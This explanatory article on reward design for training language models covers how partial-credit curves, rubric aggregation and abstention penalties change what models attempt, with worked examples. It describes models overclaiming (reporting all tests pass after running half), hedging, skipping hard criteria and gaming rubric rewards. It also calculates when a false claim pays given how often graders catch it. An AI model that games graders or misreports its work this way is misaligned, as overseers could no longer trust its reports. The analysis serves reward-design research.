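# How the shape of partial credit changes what reward-trained models attempt

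## What partial credit is and how it becomes a training reward

Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for an attempt that succeeds only in part. Examiners give it to students, and developers of large language models now give it to models during reinforcement learning, which is one part of their training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

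The developer has to choose a rule for turning partial success into a score. That rule determines how much a half-finished attempt is worth compared with a finished one, a wrong one, or no attempt. Researchers ask how much this choice explains why some models avoid risks, hedge their answers, claim more than they have done, decline to answer, or leave out the hard part of a task.

### Four ways to score one attempt

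A credit curve is the rule that maps the share of a task done correctly to the score it earns. Linear credit is proportional to the share, so a program that passes five of ten tests earns 0.5. Convex credit rises slowly at first and steeply near completion. Squaring the share, for example, gives the same program 0.25. Concave credit rises steeply and then flattens. Taking the square root of the share, for example, gives about 0.71. Threshold credit is zero below a pass mark and full at or above it, so the program earns nothing if the pass mark is seven tests and full credit if it is five. If the pass mark is all ten tests, threshold credit is all-or-nothing reward, which many papers call binary reward.

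| Tests passed | Linear | Convex (square) | Concave (square root) | Threshold at 7 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The curves differ most in how much reward each additional passed test adds. If the reward is the square of the fraction of tests passed, the first of ten tests adds 0.01 and the tenth adds 0.19. If it is the square root, the first adds 0.32 and the tenth adds 0.05. With a pass mark of seven, the seventh test adds the whole reward.

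Real training rules can have these shapes without using a square or a root. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes a puzzle reward that grows with the share of empty cells the model fills correctly and adds a large bonus for a complete solution. This is linear credit with a jump at the end, which is close to convex. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) uses threshold credit for models that answer questions about images. Its grader measures how similar an answer is to the reference answer and gives 1 if the similarity reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The cut-off starts low and rises during training.

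### From score to training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, so the same prompt yields different attempts. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide describes the training loop in three steps: sample the model, grade each sample, and train on the scores. The last step changes the model's parameters to make the token sequences in high-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the update uses only the score to measure an attempt's quality, so it treats two very different programs that both score 0.5 as equally good.

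The goal of training is to maximise the average of R(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is the model's sampled attempt, and R is the reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call R a proxy reward, to distinguish it from the ground-truth reward that would capture exactly what the developer wants. A test suite is a proxy because no finite set of tests covers every input. The credit curve is also part of the proxy, since whether half a program deserves 0.5, 0.25 or nothing depends on how useful it is.

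Calling an attempt "high-scoring" also requires a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. It samples a group of attempts (64 in that work), scores each one, and subtracts the group's average. It then rescales the differences by how widely the group's scores spread, reinforces the attempts above the average, and discourages those below it. When the grader gives only one score at the end, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's relative score, including tokens in the parts that were wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an attempt's value under GRPO is entirely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. GRPO is still in use, including by DeepSeek to train the specialist models behind its DeepSeek-V4 series.

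Suppose four attempts pass two, five, five and eight of the ten tests. With linear credit the average is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the program that passed eight, discourages the one that passed two, and does neither to the two that passed five. With squared credit the programs that passed five score 0.25, below the average of 0.295, so GRPO discourages them. With square-root credit they score slightly above the average, so GRPO reinforces them. All-or-nothing reward gives all four attempts zero, so GRPO learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives avoiding this last case as the main reason for graded rewards, which separate attempts on hard problems by how close they came instead of scoring them all zero.

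### Where the score comes from

For mathematics the usual grader is an answer checker. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a rule that requires the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the known answer. The standard score is exact match:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise

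Some rewards give partial credit for a number close to the right one, or for words that overlap with the reference answer. *What Broke & Why* warns that credit for closeness can reward a wrong method that happens to produce a nearby number, and credit for overlap can reward text that never answers the question. Partial credit can also come from rewarding something other than the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for correct formatting, with the same weight as the reward for accuracy, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns some credit.

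For code the grader is a test suite. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write s₁ to s_K for the results on K tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and compare two scores:

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

all-or-nothing reward = 1 if the program passes all K tests, and 0 otherwise

Pass-rate reward is linear credit for code. It rises in proportion to the number of tests passed, which may not match the amount of work done. For example, five of ten tests might check only trivial inputs.

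Many tasks have no answer key or tests, so developers use a rubric, a list of usually weighted criteria. A judge, which in training is normally another language model, scores the response against the rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement and classify them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no verdicts. Rubrics vary widely in length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated 7 to 20 items per prompt for questions in medicine and science. The investment-banking tasks that Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* have a median of 104 items, and checking them can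 require opening spreadsheets and slide decks.

Aggregation is the step that turns the separate verdicts into one score. The standard choice is a normalised weighted sum, where w is a criterion's weight and v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_kv_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Gunjal and colleagues point out that exact match is the special case with a single criterion. Pass-rate reward is the case where each test is a criterion and all criteria have equal weight.

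A medical question shows what the sum allows. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, uses the prompt "My baby has a fever." An invented five-item rubric for it, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to their categories, could look like this:

- The reply states clearly when to seek emergency care (essential, 1.0).
- The reply asks how old the baby is (important, 0.7).
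- The reply explains how to take the temperature (important, 0.7).
- The reply suggests fluids (optional, 0.3).
- The reply avoids recommending aspirin (a pitfall, 0.9).

The weights add up to 3.6. A reply that does everything except mention emergency care scores 2.6 / 3.6, or 0.72. This is additive aggregation, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group of criteria only when the response meets all of them. With the same criteria and weights, the reply drops to 1.9 / 3.6, or 0.53, if the emergency advice and the question about age form one such group, and to zero if all five items form a single group. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices.

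Papers differ in how they score undesirable content. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give it negative weights and divide by the total of the positive weights alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds credit for each undesirable thing a response avoids and divides by the total of all weights, ignoring sign. With positive weights totaling 10 and one penalty of 5, an empty reply earns 0 under the first method and 5 / 15, or 0.33, under the second. Under the fever rubric, a blank reply likewise earns 0.25 because it does not recommend aspirin.

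The verdicts can also be graded rather than yes or no. Fan and colleagues analyse scores that reflect how confident the judge is that a response meets a criterion, which amounts to partial credit within each item. Gunjal and colleagues also try what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. In that case nobody has specified a credit curve, so any curve depends on how the judge tends to assign ratings.

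### The behaviours at issue

The terms below describe outputs. They imply nothing about motive, and one response can show several of them at once.

- Playing safe is taking a route that reliably earns some credit over one that might earn all of it or none. A model writes a slow brute-force program that passes the small tests, when a faster algorithm could pass every test but might not work at all.
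- Hedging is offering several answers, or heavy qualifications, so as to earn credit whichever answer is right. Asked for the year of a treaty, a model replies that it was 1647 or 1648, though some would say 1649.
- Overclaiming is asserting more than the model knows or reporting more than it has done. A coding model writes that all tests pass after running half of them.
- Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know." Exact match gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. A three-way reward, which papers call a ternary reward, sets separate scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, such as 1, 0 and −1.
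- Skipping a hard part is completing the easy portions of a task and omitting the difficult one. The reply about the feverish baby covers fluids and thermometers and leaves out when to go to hospital.

Whether any of these is a fault depends on the task. A doctor may prefer a hedged diagnosis to a confident wrong one, and half a translation is more useful to most people than half a bridge design.

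### Judge errors and credit for steps

Two other problems in reward design are easy to confuse with the shape of the credit. One is a wrong verdict by the judge, such as marking the emergency advice as present when the reply never mentions it. Every verdict on the reply that scored 0.72 was correct, so a better judge would give it the same score. Plesner and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and code, where a deterministic check can establish whether an answer is right but not what to reward or by how much. Researchers study judge error by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. Dücker and colleagues, for example, had two practising investment bankers assess each criterion independently and a senior reviewer resolve their disagreements.

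The two problems interact. On a rubric of ten equally weighted items, one wrong verdict changes a linear score by 0.1. Under threshold credit, the same mistake can change the score from 0 to 1 if the response is one item short of the pass mark.

Developers can also choose where in an attempt the reward goes, by giving credit for intermediate steps of reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* contrasts outcome supervision, which gives one score at the end of an attempt, with process supervision, which gives a score at the end of every reasoning step. Under process supervision, a proof that goes wrong at its fourth step can earn something for the first three. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for reaching intermediate results found in a reference solution. An attempt that skips some of these results but gets further also receives full credit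 for the ones it skipped, so a complete solution isn't penalized for taking a shortcut. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) estimates which single tokens caused a response to meet or violate each requirement. A developer can combine any of these methods with a linear, convex, concave or threshold score for the finished output. Here, "credit curve" refers to the score for the finished output.

### Kinds of evidence

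Theoretical work starts from a simplified learner and derives which attempts score best, or which way the training update moves the model. It can show that a mechanism exists and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is in a real system. Shang and colleagues, for instance, analyse a model with a simple mathematical form, trained on a single prompt with exact updates, then use experiments to check whether their conclusions hold beyond this setting.

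A controlled training experiment keeps the starting model, dataset and algorithm fixed and changes only the reward. If the resulting models differ by more than repeated runs with the same reward do, the reward is the likely cause. These experiments give the most direct evidence of how the reward affects a model's behavior, but they are expensive, so researchers usually use small models and short runs. Li and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters for 768 update steps, and larger models or longer training might give different results.

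Studies of exams and schools look at people whose marks, and sometimes careers, depended on a scoring rule, and some cover the periods before and after the rule changed. These studies can show how people respond to an incentive they know about. They apply to models only by analogy, because a student reads the rule and decides what to do, while a model in training may never see the rule and changes through thousands of small updates.

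Researchers can observe released models to learn whether and how often a behaviour occurs in the systems people use, and whether it varies with the scoring rule stated in a prompt. These observations are weak evidence about causes, because released models differ in far more than their rewards and outsiders seldom know what those rewards were.

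## Theory: which attempts each shape of credit makes worthwhile

The simplest theory of partial credit assumes that a model makes whichever attempt has the highest expected score, which is the average of the attempt's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Training pushes a model towards a high average reward, so the assumption describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. This can hold even if the model has no information about how the grader works.

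### Safe or ambitious

Suppose there are two ways to approach a task. A safe plan is certain to complete exactly half of it. An ambitious plan completes all of it with probability p and otherwise completes nothing. Finished work scores 1 under every curve considered here, so the ambitious plan has an expected score of p. The safe plan earns whatever the curve gives for half. The ambitious plan is therefore better when

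p > credit for half the task

| Credit curve | Credit for half | The ambitious plan pays when p is |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | above 0 |
| Convex (square) | 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| Linear | 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Concave (square root) | 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| Threshold at half | 1 | never better (a tie at p = 1) |

If p is 0.4, the ambitious plan completes 40% of the task on average, less than the safe plan, but squared credit still gives it a higher average reward, 0.4 against 0.25. If p is 0.6, the ambitious plan completes more on average, but square-root credit gives the safe plan a higher average reward, 0.71 against 0.6. Of the curves in the table, only linear credit always ranks the two plans by the average amount of work done. That ranking is wrong when half-finished work is useless, because the ambitious plan is then better even if p is 0.4.

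Failed attempts often leave something behind, which makes ambition cheaper. If a failed ambitious plan still completes a fifth of the task, it pays when

p > (credit for half − credit for a fifth) / (1 − credit for a fifth)

The break-even point then falls from 0.5 to 0.375 under linear credit, from 0.25 to 0.22 under squared credit, and from 0.71 to 0.47 under square-root credit. It stays at 0 under all-or-nothing reward and at 1 under a pass mark of one half, because neither rule gives any credit for a fifth.

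The pattern follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average, and for a concave function it is at most that value. When p is 0.5, both plans complete half the task on average and differ only in how much their outcomes vary. Squared credit gives the variable plan 0.5 and the steady one 0.25, square-root credit gives them 0.5 and 0.71, and linear credit gives both 0.5. More generally, spreading outcomes further apart without changing their average never lowers the expected score under convex credit and never raises it under concave credit.

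*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies the same problem in pay. It considers a worker who can freely add random variation to output without changing its average. The worker gains by gambling wherever their utility is convex in output, so the employer's best contract makes it concave. If the worker cares only about average pay, and pay can't fall below a floor, a linear contract maximises the employer's profit.

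A model that maximises expected score is like that worker in that only the average affects its choices. But the employer in this analysis wants to keep wages down, while a high reward costs a developer nothing, so only the incentive to gamble carries over to training. Linear credit puts as much weight on the final parts of a task as a curve can without rewarding extra variation, but that doesn't make it the best curve for every task.

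### Where the model stands relative to a pass mark

Threshold credit is flat, jumps at the pass mark, and is then flat again, so it is neither convex nor concave over its whole range. Suppose there are ten tests and the pass mark is seven. A program that reliably passes six tests earns nothing, while a riskier one that passes either three or nine, with equal probability, also averages six but has an expected score of 0.5. A program that reliably passes eight earns full credit, while a riskier one that passes either six or ten, with equal probability, earns only 0.5 on average. The same pass mark therefore rewards risk when the model's usual work falls below it and caution when that work is above it.

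Small changes in the pass mark can therefore reverse the best choice. The safe plan above completes exactly half the task, so the ambitious plan is never better when the pass mark is 50%, but it is better at any p above zero when the pass mark is 51%. A cut-off that rises during training, like the one in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment*, could likewise stop a safe answer from earning any reward.

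*Risk-Taking & Optimal Contracts*, a set of slides by Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, gives a general way to calculate what gambling is worth. An agent that can gamble freely receives the concave closure of its payoff, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original. For a pass mark of seven tests, the closure is a straight line from 0 at no tests to 1 at seven, and flat after that. A model able to pass 3.5 tests on average could earn 0.5 by passing seven half the time and none the other half. For squared credit, the closure is the same straight line as linear credit. Few real tasks allow such precise gambles, so the closure is an upper limit on what risk-taking can earn.

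Position matters in contests too. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a contestant does better with a more variable performance when fewer than half the contestants win, and with a less variable one when more than half do. This is because the winning mark is above a contestant's typical performance when there are few winners, and below it when there are many.

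### Answer or abstain

An abstention is a safe plan with a fixed score. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer −c, and let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. Then

expected score of answering = q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

This is more than a, so answering pays, when

q > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If the model's confidence matches its true chance of being right, the right-hand side is the confidence it needs before it should answer. This fraction is the position of the abstention score on the range from the wrong-answer score to the right-answer score.

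| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. The proof assumes only that the list of plausible responses is finite and that one of them is right. At least one response then has a positive probability of being right, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining. The row with a penalty of 4 comes from *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which uses that penalty to score question-answering products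 that should reply only when they are at least 80% sure.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Examiners use the same arithmetic when they deduct a third of a mark for a wrong answer on a four-option test. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.25, the success rate of a blind guess.

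Three rows of the table share a bar of 0.75 because adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the best choice unchanged. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that an error penalty of L leads to the same best choice as a reward of L / (1 + L) for abstaining. They state the abstention reward in their prompts because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing is worthwhile when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, abstaining scores 0 and a mistake scores −t, where t is the bar. For a bar of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a mistake scores −0.85, so answering has an expected score of q − 0.85.

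A developer can also start from the bar and work back to the penalty. If an abstention scores zero, a penalty of

c = t / (1 − t)

sets the bar at t. The penalty grows quickly as t approaches 1. It is 1 at a bar of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating this rule in the prompt. That preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version has the correct value of 3.

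Ranking the outcomes doesn't settle where the bar should be. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI specified only that a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Every bar strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with that order. The right bar depends on the use. In their example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift.

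The bar is the minimum confidence at which the model should answer, so accuracy on the answered questions is usually higher than the bar. Suppose a model faces four questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With no penalty, it should answer all four and can expect to get 66% of them right. With a penalty of 1, it should skip the last question, which raises expected accuracy to 78%. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only the first two, with an expected accuracy of 87.5%, and with a penalty of 9, only the first, with an expected accuracy of 95%. As the penalty rises from 0 to 9, the expected number of right answers falls from 2.65 to 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy on answered questions is at least t for any model that has accurate confidence and follows the rule exactly.

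They also point out that a fixed penalty gives only one such trade-off, so a user with different needs generally requires a different or retrained model. This is one argument for stating the bar in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model may then be best at every bar, but that when the bar is unstated, no single model is best in general except one that is always right.

Overclaiming follows similar arithmetic, with the added complication that a grader may miss a false claim. Suppose a coding model can report that its program works or admit that it isn't sure. The claim scores 1 if it is true or if nobody catches it, and −c if the grader catches it as false. If the grader catches a share v of false claims, and an admission scores zero, the claim pays when

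q > 1 − 1 / (v(1 + c))

With a penalty of 3 and a grader that catches every false claim, a claim is worth making only if its probability of being true is above 0.75. If the grader catches half of false claims, this threshold falls to 0.5. If it catches a quarter, the threshold falls to zero, so the penalty no longer deters any claim that has some chance of being true.

### Hedging

A list of answers is more likely than a single answer to contain the right one. Whether listing pays depends on how quickly credit falls as the list grows. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, work this out for classifiers that can return several labels. In their model, a list without the right answer scores zero, and a list that contains it earns credit that depends only on its length:

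expected score = credit for that length × probability that the list contains the right answer

The best list of any given length holds the most probable candidates, so only one list of each length needs checking. Suppose three candidate answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to answers the model can't produce.

| Credit rule | List one | List two | List three |
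|---|---|---|---|
| Any match earns full credit | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Credit divided by list length | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Only a single answer can score | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that are listed. If there is one right answer, a list of length s that contains it has a precision of 1/s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 / (1 + s). Such a list earns 1 with one answer, 0.67 with two, and 0.5 with three. Listing two is best because the second candidate raises the chance of including the right answer enough to make up for the lower credit, and the third doesn't.

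The same comparison shows that adding one more answer to a list of s answers raises the expected F1 score when the new answer's probability is more than the list's total probability divided by s + 1. The second candidate is worth adding because its probability is 0.3, which is above 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. The third is not, because its probability is only 0.1 and it would have to be above 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27.

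A developer can adjust the amount of hedging with the F-beta score, which gives recall more weight when beta is above 1 and precision more weight when it is below 1. With the same three candidates, the best strategy is to give one answer when beta is 0.5 and all three when beta is 3.

Mortier and colleagues prove that if the credit for a list of length s is at most 1/s, a single answer is always among the best choices. Dividing the list's total probability by its length gives the average probability of its answers, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely one. In their example, ten labels each have a probability of 0.1. Dividing by length gives the full list an expected score of 0.1, the same as any single label, while F1 gives it 0.18. They regard this property of dividing by length as a defect, and they have medical diagnosis in mind, where a short list of possible diseases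 helps a doctor decide what to investigate. The same property is an advantage for a developer who wants the model to commit to an answer.

Vague answers are another kind of hedge. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the season and 30% sure of the exact day, and the grader gives half credit for naming the right season and nothing for a wrong day. The vague answer has an expected score of 0.45 and the specific one 0.3. Under exact-match grading, the vague answer earns nothing, so the specific guess is better even though it will probably be wrong.

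Rubric rewards can encourage hedging across a whole response. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Eat Your Precision* that a weighted share of satisfied criteria is a measure of recall. Unless a criterion forbids it, an extra sentence can't lower the reward, so adding one raises the expected reward whenever it has any chance of satisfying another criterion. This is the top row of the answer-or-abstain table applied to each sentence. They propose an F-beta reward instead, where precision is roughly the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Under F1, a sprawling reply with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while a tighter one with 0.7 on both scores 0.7. A reward based on recall alone would rank the sprawling reply higher.

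### Skipping the hard part

Suppose a task has two equally weighted criteria, and the model's responses meet the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. Under additive aggregation, the expected score is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.55. Raising the success rate on either criterion by ten percentage points adds the same 0.05 to that score.

Under conjunctive aggregation, the response earns credit only if it meets both criteria. If the two successes are independent, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. An improvement on one criterion is now multiplied by the probability of meeting the other, so a gain of ten percentage points adds 0.09 to the expected score on the hard criterion and 0.02 on the easy one.

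These figures assume the two criteria are met independently. If responses that meet the hard criterion always meet the easy one too, the expected score is 0.2, and further improvement on the easy criterion alone adds nothing.

When two items add equal credit, a model has reason to skip the one that takes more to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about medical rubrics. A correct decision about urgency can earn the same credit as a reminder to drink fluids, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do, while the reminder takes almost no effort. Earning credit may also use up space in a reply of limited length, or training that could have improved another skill.

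Suppose a given amount of effort raises the success rate by 8 percentage points on the easy criterion or 5 on the hard one. Under the sum, expected reward rises by 0.04 if the effort goes to the easy criterion and by 0.025 if it goes to the hard one, so the easy one is the better choice. Under the conjunction, the gains are 0.016 and 0.045, so the hard one is better. A sum could also favor the hard criterion if it gave that criterion more than 1.6 times the weight of the easy one. But the weight needed depends on how fast the model is improving at each criterion, which changes during training.

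*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured these incentives directly, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. When the same criteria were grouped and an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to get credit for it, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. The product rule may explain this small drop, since an answer that already fails a group has no credit left to lose there.

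The same effect can make a difficult task not worth attempting. Suppose working on the easy part reduces reward by 0.05 and succeeds with probability 0.9, working on the hard part reduces reward by 0.10 and succeeds with probability h, and a part left alone always fails. The table shows expected scores after these deductions.

| h | Sum: easy part only | Sum: both parts | Conjunction: both parts | Conjunction: neither part |
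|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.325 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |

The hard part is worth attempting under the sum when h is above 0.2, and the whole task is worth attempting under the conjunction when h is above 0.17. So when h is 0.18, the best response is to attempt only the easy part under the sum and both parts under the conjunction. When h is 0.05, the easy part is still worth attempting under the sum, but nothing is under the conjunction. Below 0.17, the conjunction therefore replaces half-finished work with no work, which is worse if the easy half would have been useful.

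Larger groups make this worse. In a group of ten independent criteria, if the model meets each of nine 90% of the time, the marginal value of meeting the tenth is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, compared with 0.1 under an equally weighted sum. If it meets each of the nine half the time, the value is 0.002. Requiring all ten gives a stronger incentive than the sum only when the model meets each of the other nine more than about 77% of the time.

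*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses an intermediate scheme that divides each rubric into two to five groups and adds up the group scores. A response can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and a criterion the model has no hope of meeting removes the incentive to attempt other criteria only within its own group.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

These calculations identify the best attempt under a rule, but training may never reach it. Shang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, training can stall for arbitrarily long periods around outputs with mediocre reward if the starting model is more likely to produce them than the best outputs. Complete solutions can therefore remain rare even when they score highest.

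Two rules with the same optimum can also train a model differently, and a change that moves the optimum may have little effect on training. He et al. show how this happens with GRPO. Suppose three attempts in a group of four are right and one is wrong. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the right attempts get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 9. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 0.5 confidence and a penalty of 9 above 0.9, but the update from this group is identical. The size of the penalty can affect the update only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

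The answer-or-abstain rule also requires the model to know its chance of success, which it may not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scores provide an incentive but don't ensure that the model knows this chance. Telling a model the rule doesn't solve this either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the stated penalty for an error far outweighed the possible reward. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain". Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the average abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

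## Theory: how gradient training responds to partial credit

Training can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, so a common attempt with a moderate score can increase in probability faster than a rare attempt with a perfect score.

### Why common attempts gain first

Shang and colleagues analyse this in a very simple model. There is one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. The model stores a number for each output, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so that an output with a higher logit is more likely. In the basic case, reinforcing one output has no direct effect on the logits of the others. Training then changes each logit at the rate

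probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

The term in brackets is the output's advantage. The probability matters because an output the model produces ten times as often as another has ten times as many chances to be reinforced.

Training generally makes an output less likely if it scores below the model's current average, which limits the harm that partial credit can do. Half credit for half a program therefore tends to make half-finished programs more likely when the model averages 0.2, but less likely when it averages 0.7. Credit for outputs that the model almost never produces has almost no effect on training.

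Outputs that are both common and above average in reward cause the trouble. In the paper's example, a perfect output scores 1, a middling one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the perfect output starts with a probability of 0.05, the middling one with 0.5, and each of nine others with 0.05. The average reward is then 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
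|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad output | 0.05 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 |

The perfect output has the largest advantage, but the middling one's logit rises eight times as fast. Because probabilities add up to 1, an output becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate for all outputs. That average rate is 0.18 here, so the perfect output becomes less likely from the start, even though training raises its logit.

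The middling output then replaces the bad ones, bringing the average reward close to 0.8. The perfect output's advantage shrinks to about 0.2, and its logit changes at a rate equal to that advantage times its probability, which is now much smaller. Once a softmax model is nearly certain of one output, all its logits change very slowly. If only the perfect and middling outputs remain, and the perfect one's probability has fallen to 0.001, returning to 0.5 takes about 2,500 units of training time. From 0.0001, it takes about 25,000.

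Without partial credit, training moves toward the perfect output without first moving toward the middling one. If the middling output also scores −1, the average reward starts at −0.9, so the perfect output's logit rises at a rate of 0.095 and the middling one's falls at 0.05.

The theorem compares how long training takes to get close to the best reward in these two cases. If the perfect output starts with probability π, training takes time at least of the order of π^(−14/13) with credit for the middling output, and at most of the order of π^(−1) without it. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as π approaches zero, which is the sense in which escape can take arbitrarily long. Their ratio grows much more slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when π is one in a million, although the true delay could be longer than the bound.

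A moderately convex curve would not help much in this example. Squaring the middling score gives 0.64, but the logit for middling work still rises much faster than the logit for perfect work, at 0.36 compared with 0.054. A bonus would have to raise the reward for perfect work from 1 to about 5.8 for its logit to rise as fast. A curve can therefore make the ambitious attempt worthwhile and still be much too weak to make the model learn it.

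The variance of rewards at the start of training is also a poor guide to which reward to choose, even though very low variance is known to slow this kind of training. Here the initial variance is 0.82 with credit for the middling output and 0.19 without it, yet training stalls when that credit is given. The variance under that reward collapses later, when nearly every attempt produces the middling output.

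### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes an extreme starting point. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the perfect output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad outputs with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, so the middling output must start above 90%. Simulations by Shang and colleagues show the same stall from milder starting points, including one with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5.

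The theorem also assumes exact gradients, meaning that every possible output contributes to each update, whereas real training uses a sample of outputs. If the perfect output has a probability of 0.05, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of not including it. Simulations with sampled gradients showed similar stalls. The assumption of a single prompt may matter more, because it rules out learning a skill on one problem and using it on another. However, Shang and colleagues found the predicted effect in some instruction-following tasks with a real language model, where none of these simplifications apply.

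Another assumption is that reinforcing one output doesn't change the logits of the others. In a real model, outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one does change the logits of others. The analysis represents this by giving each output a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Reinforcing one output raises another's logit if the inner product of their vectors is positive, meaning the vectors point in similar directions, and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

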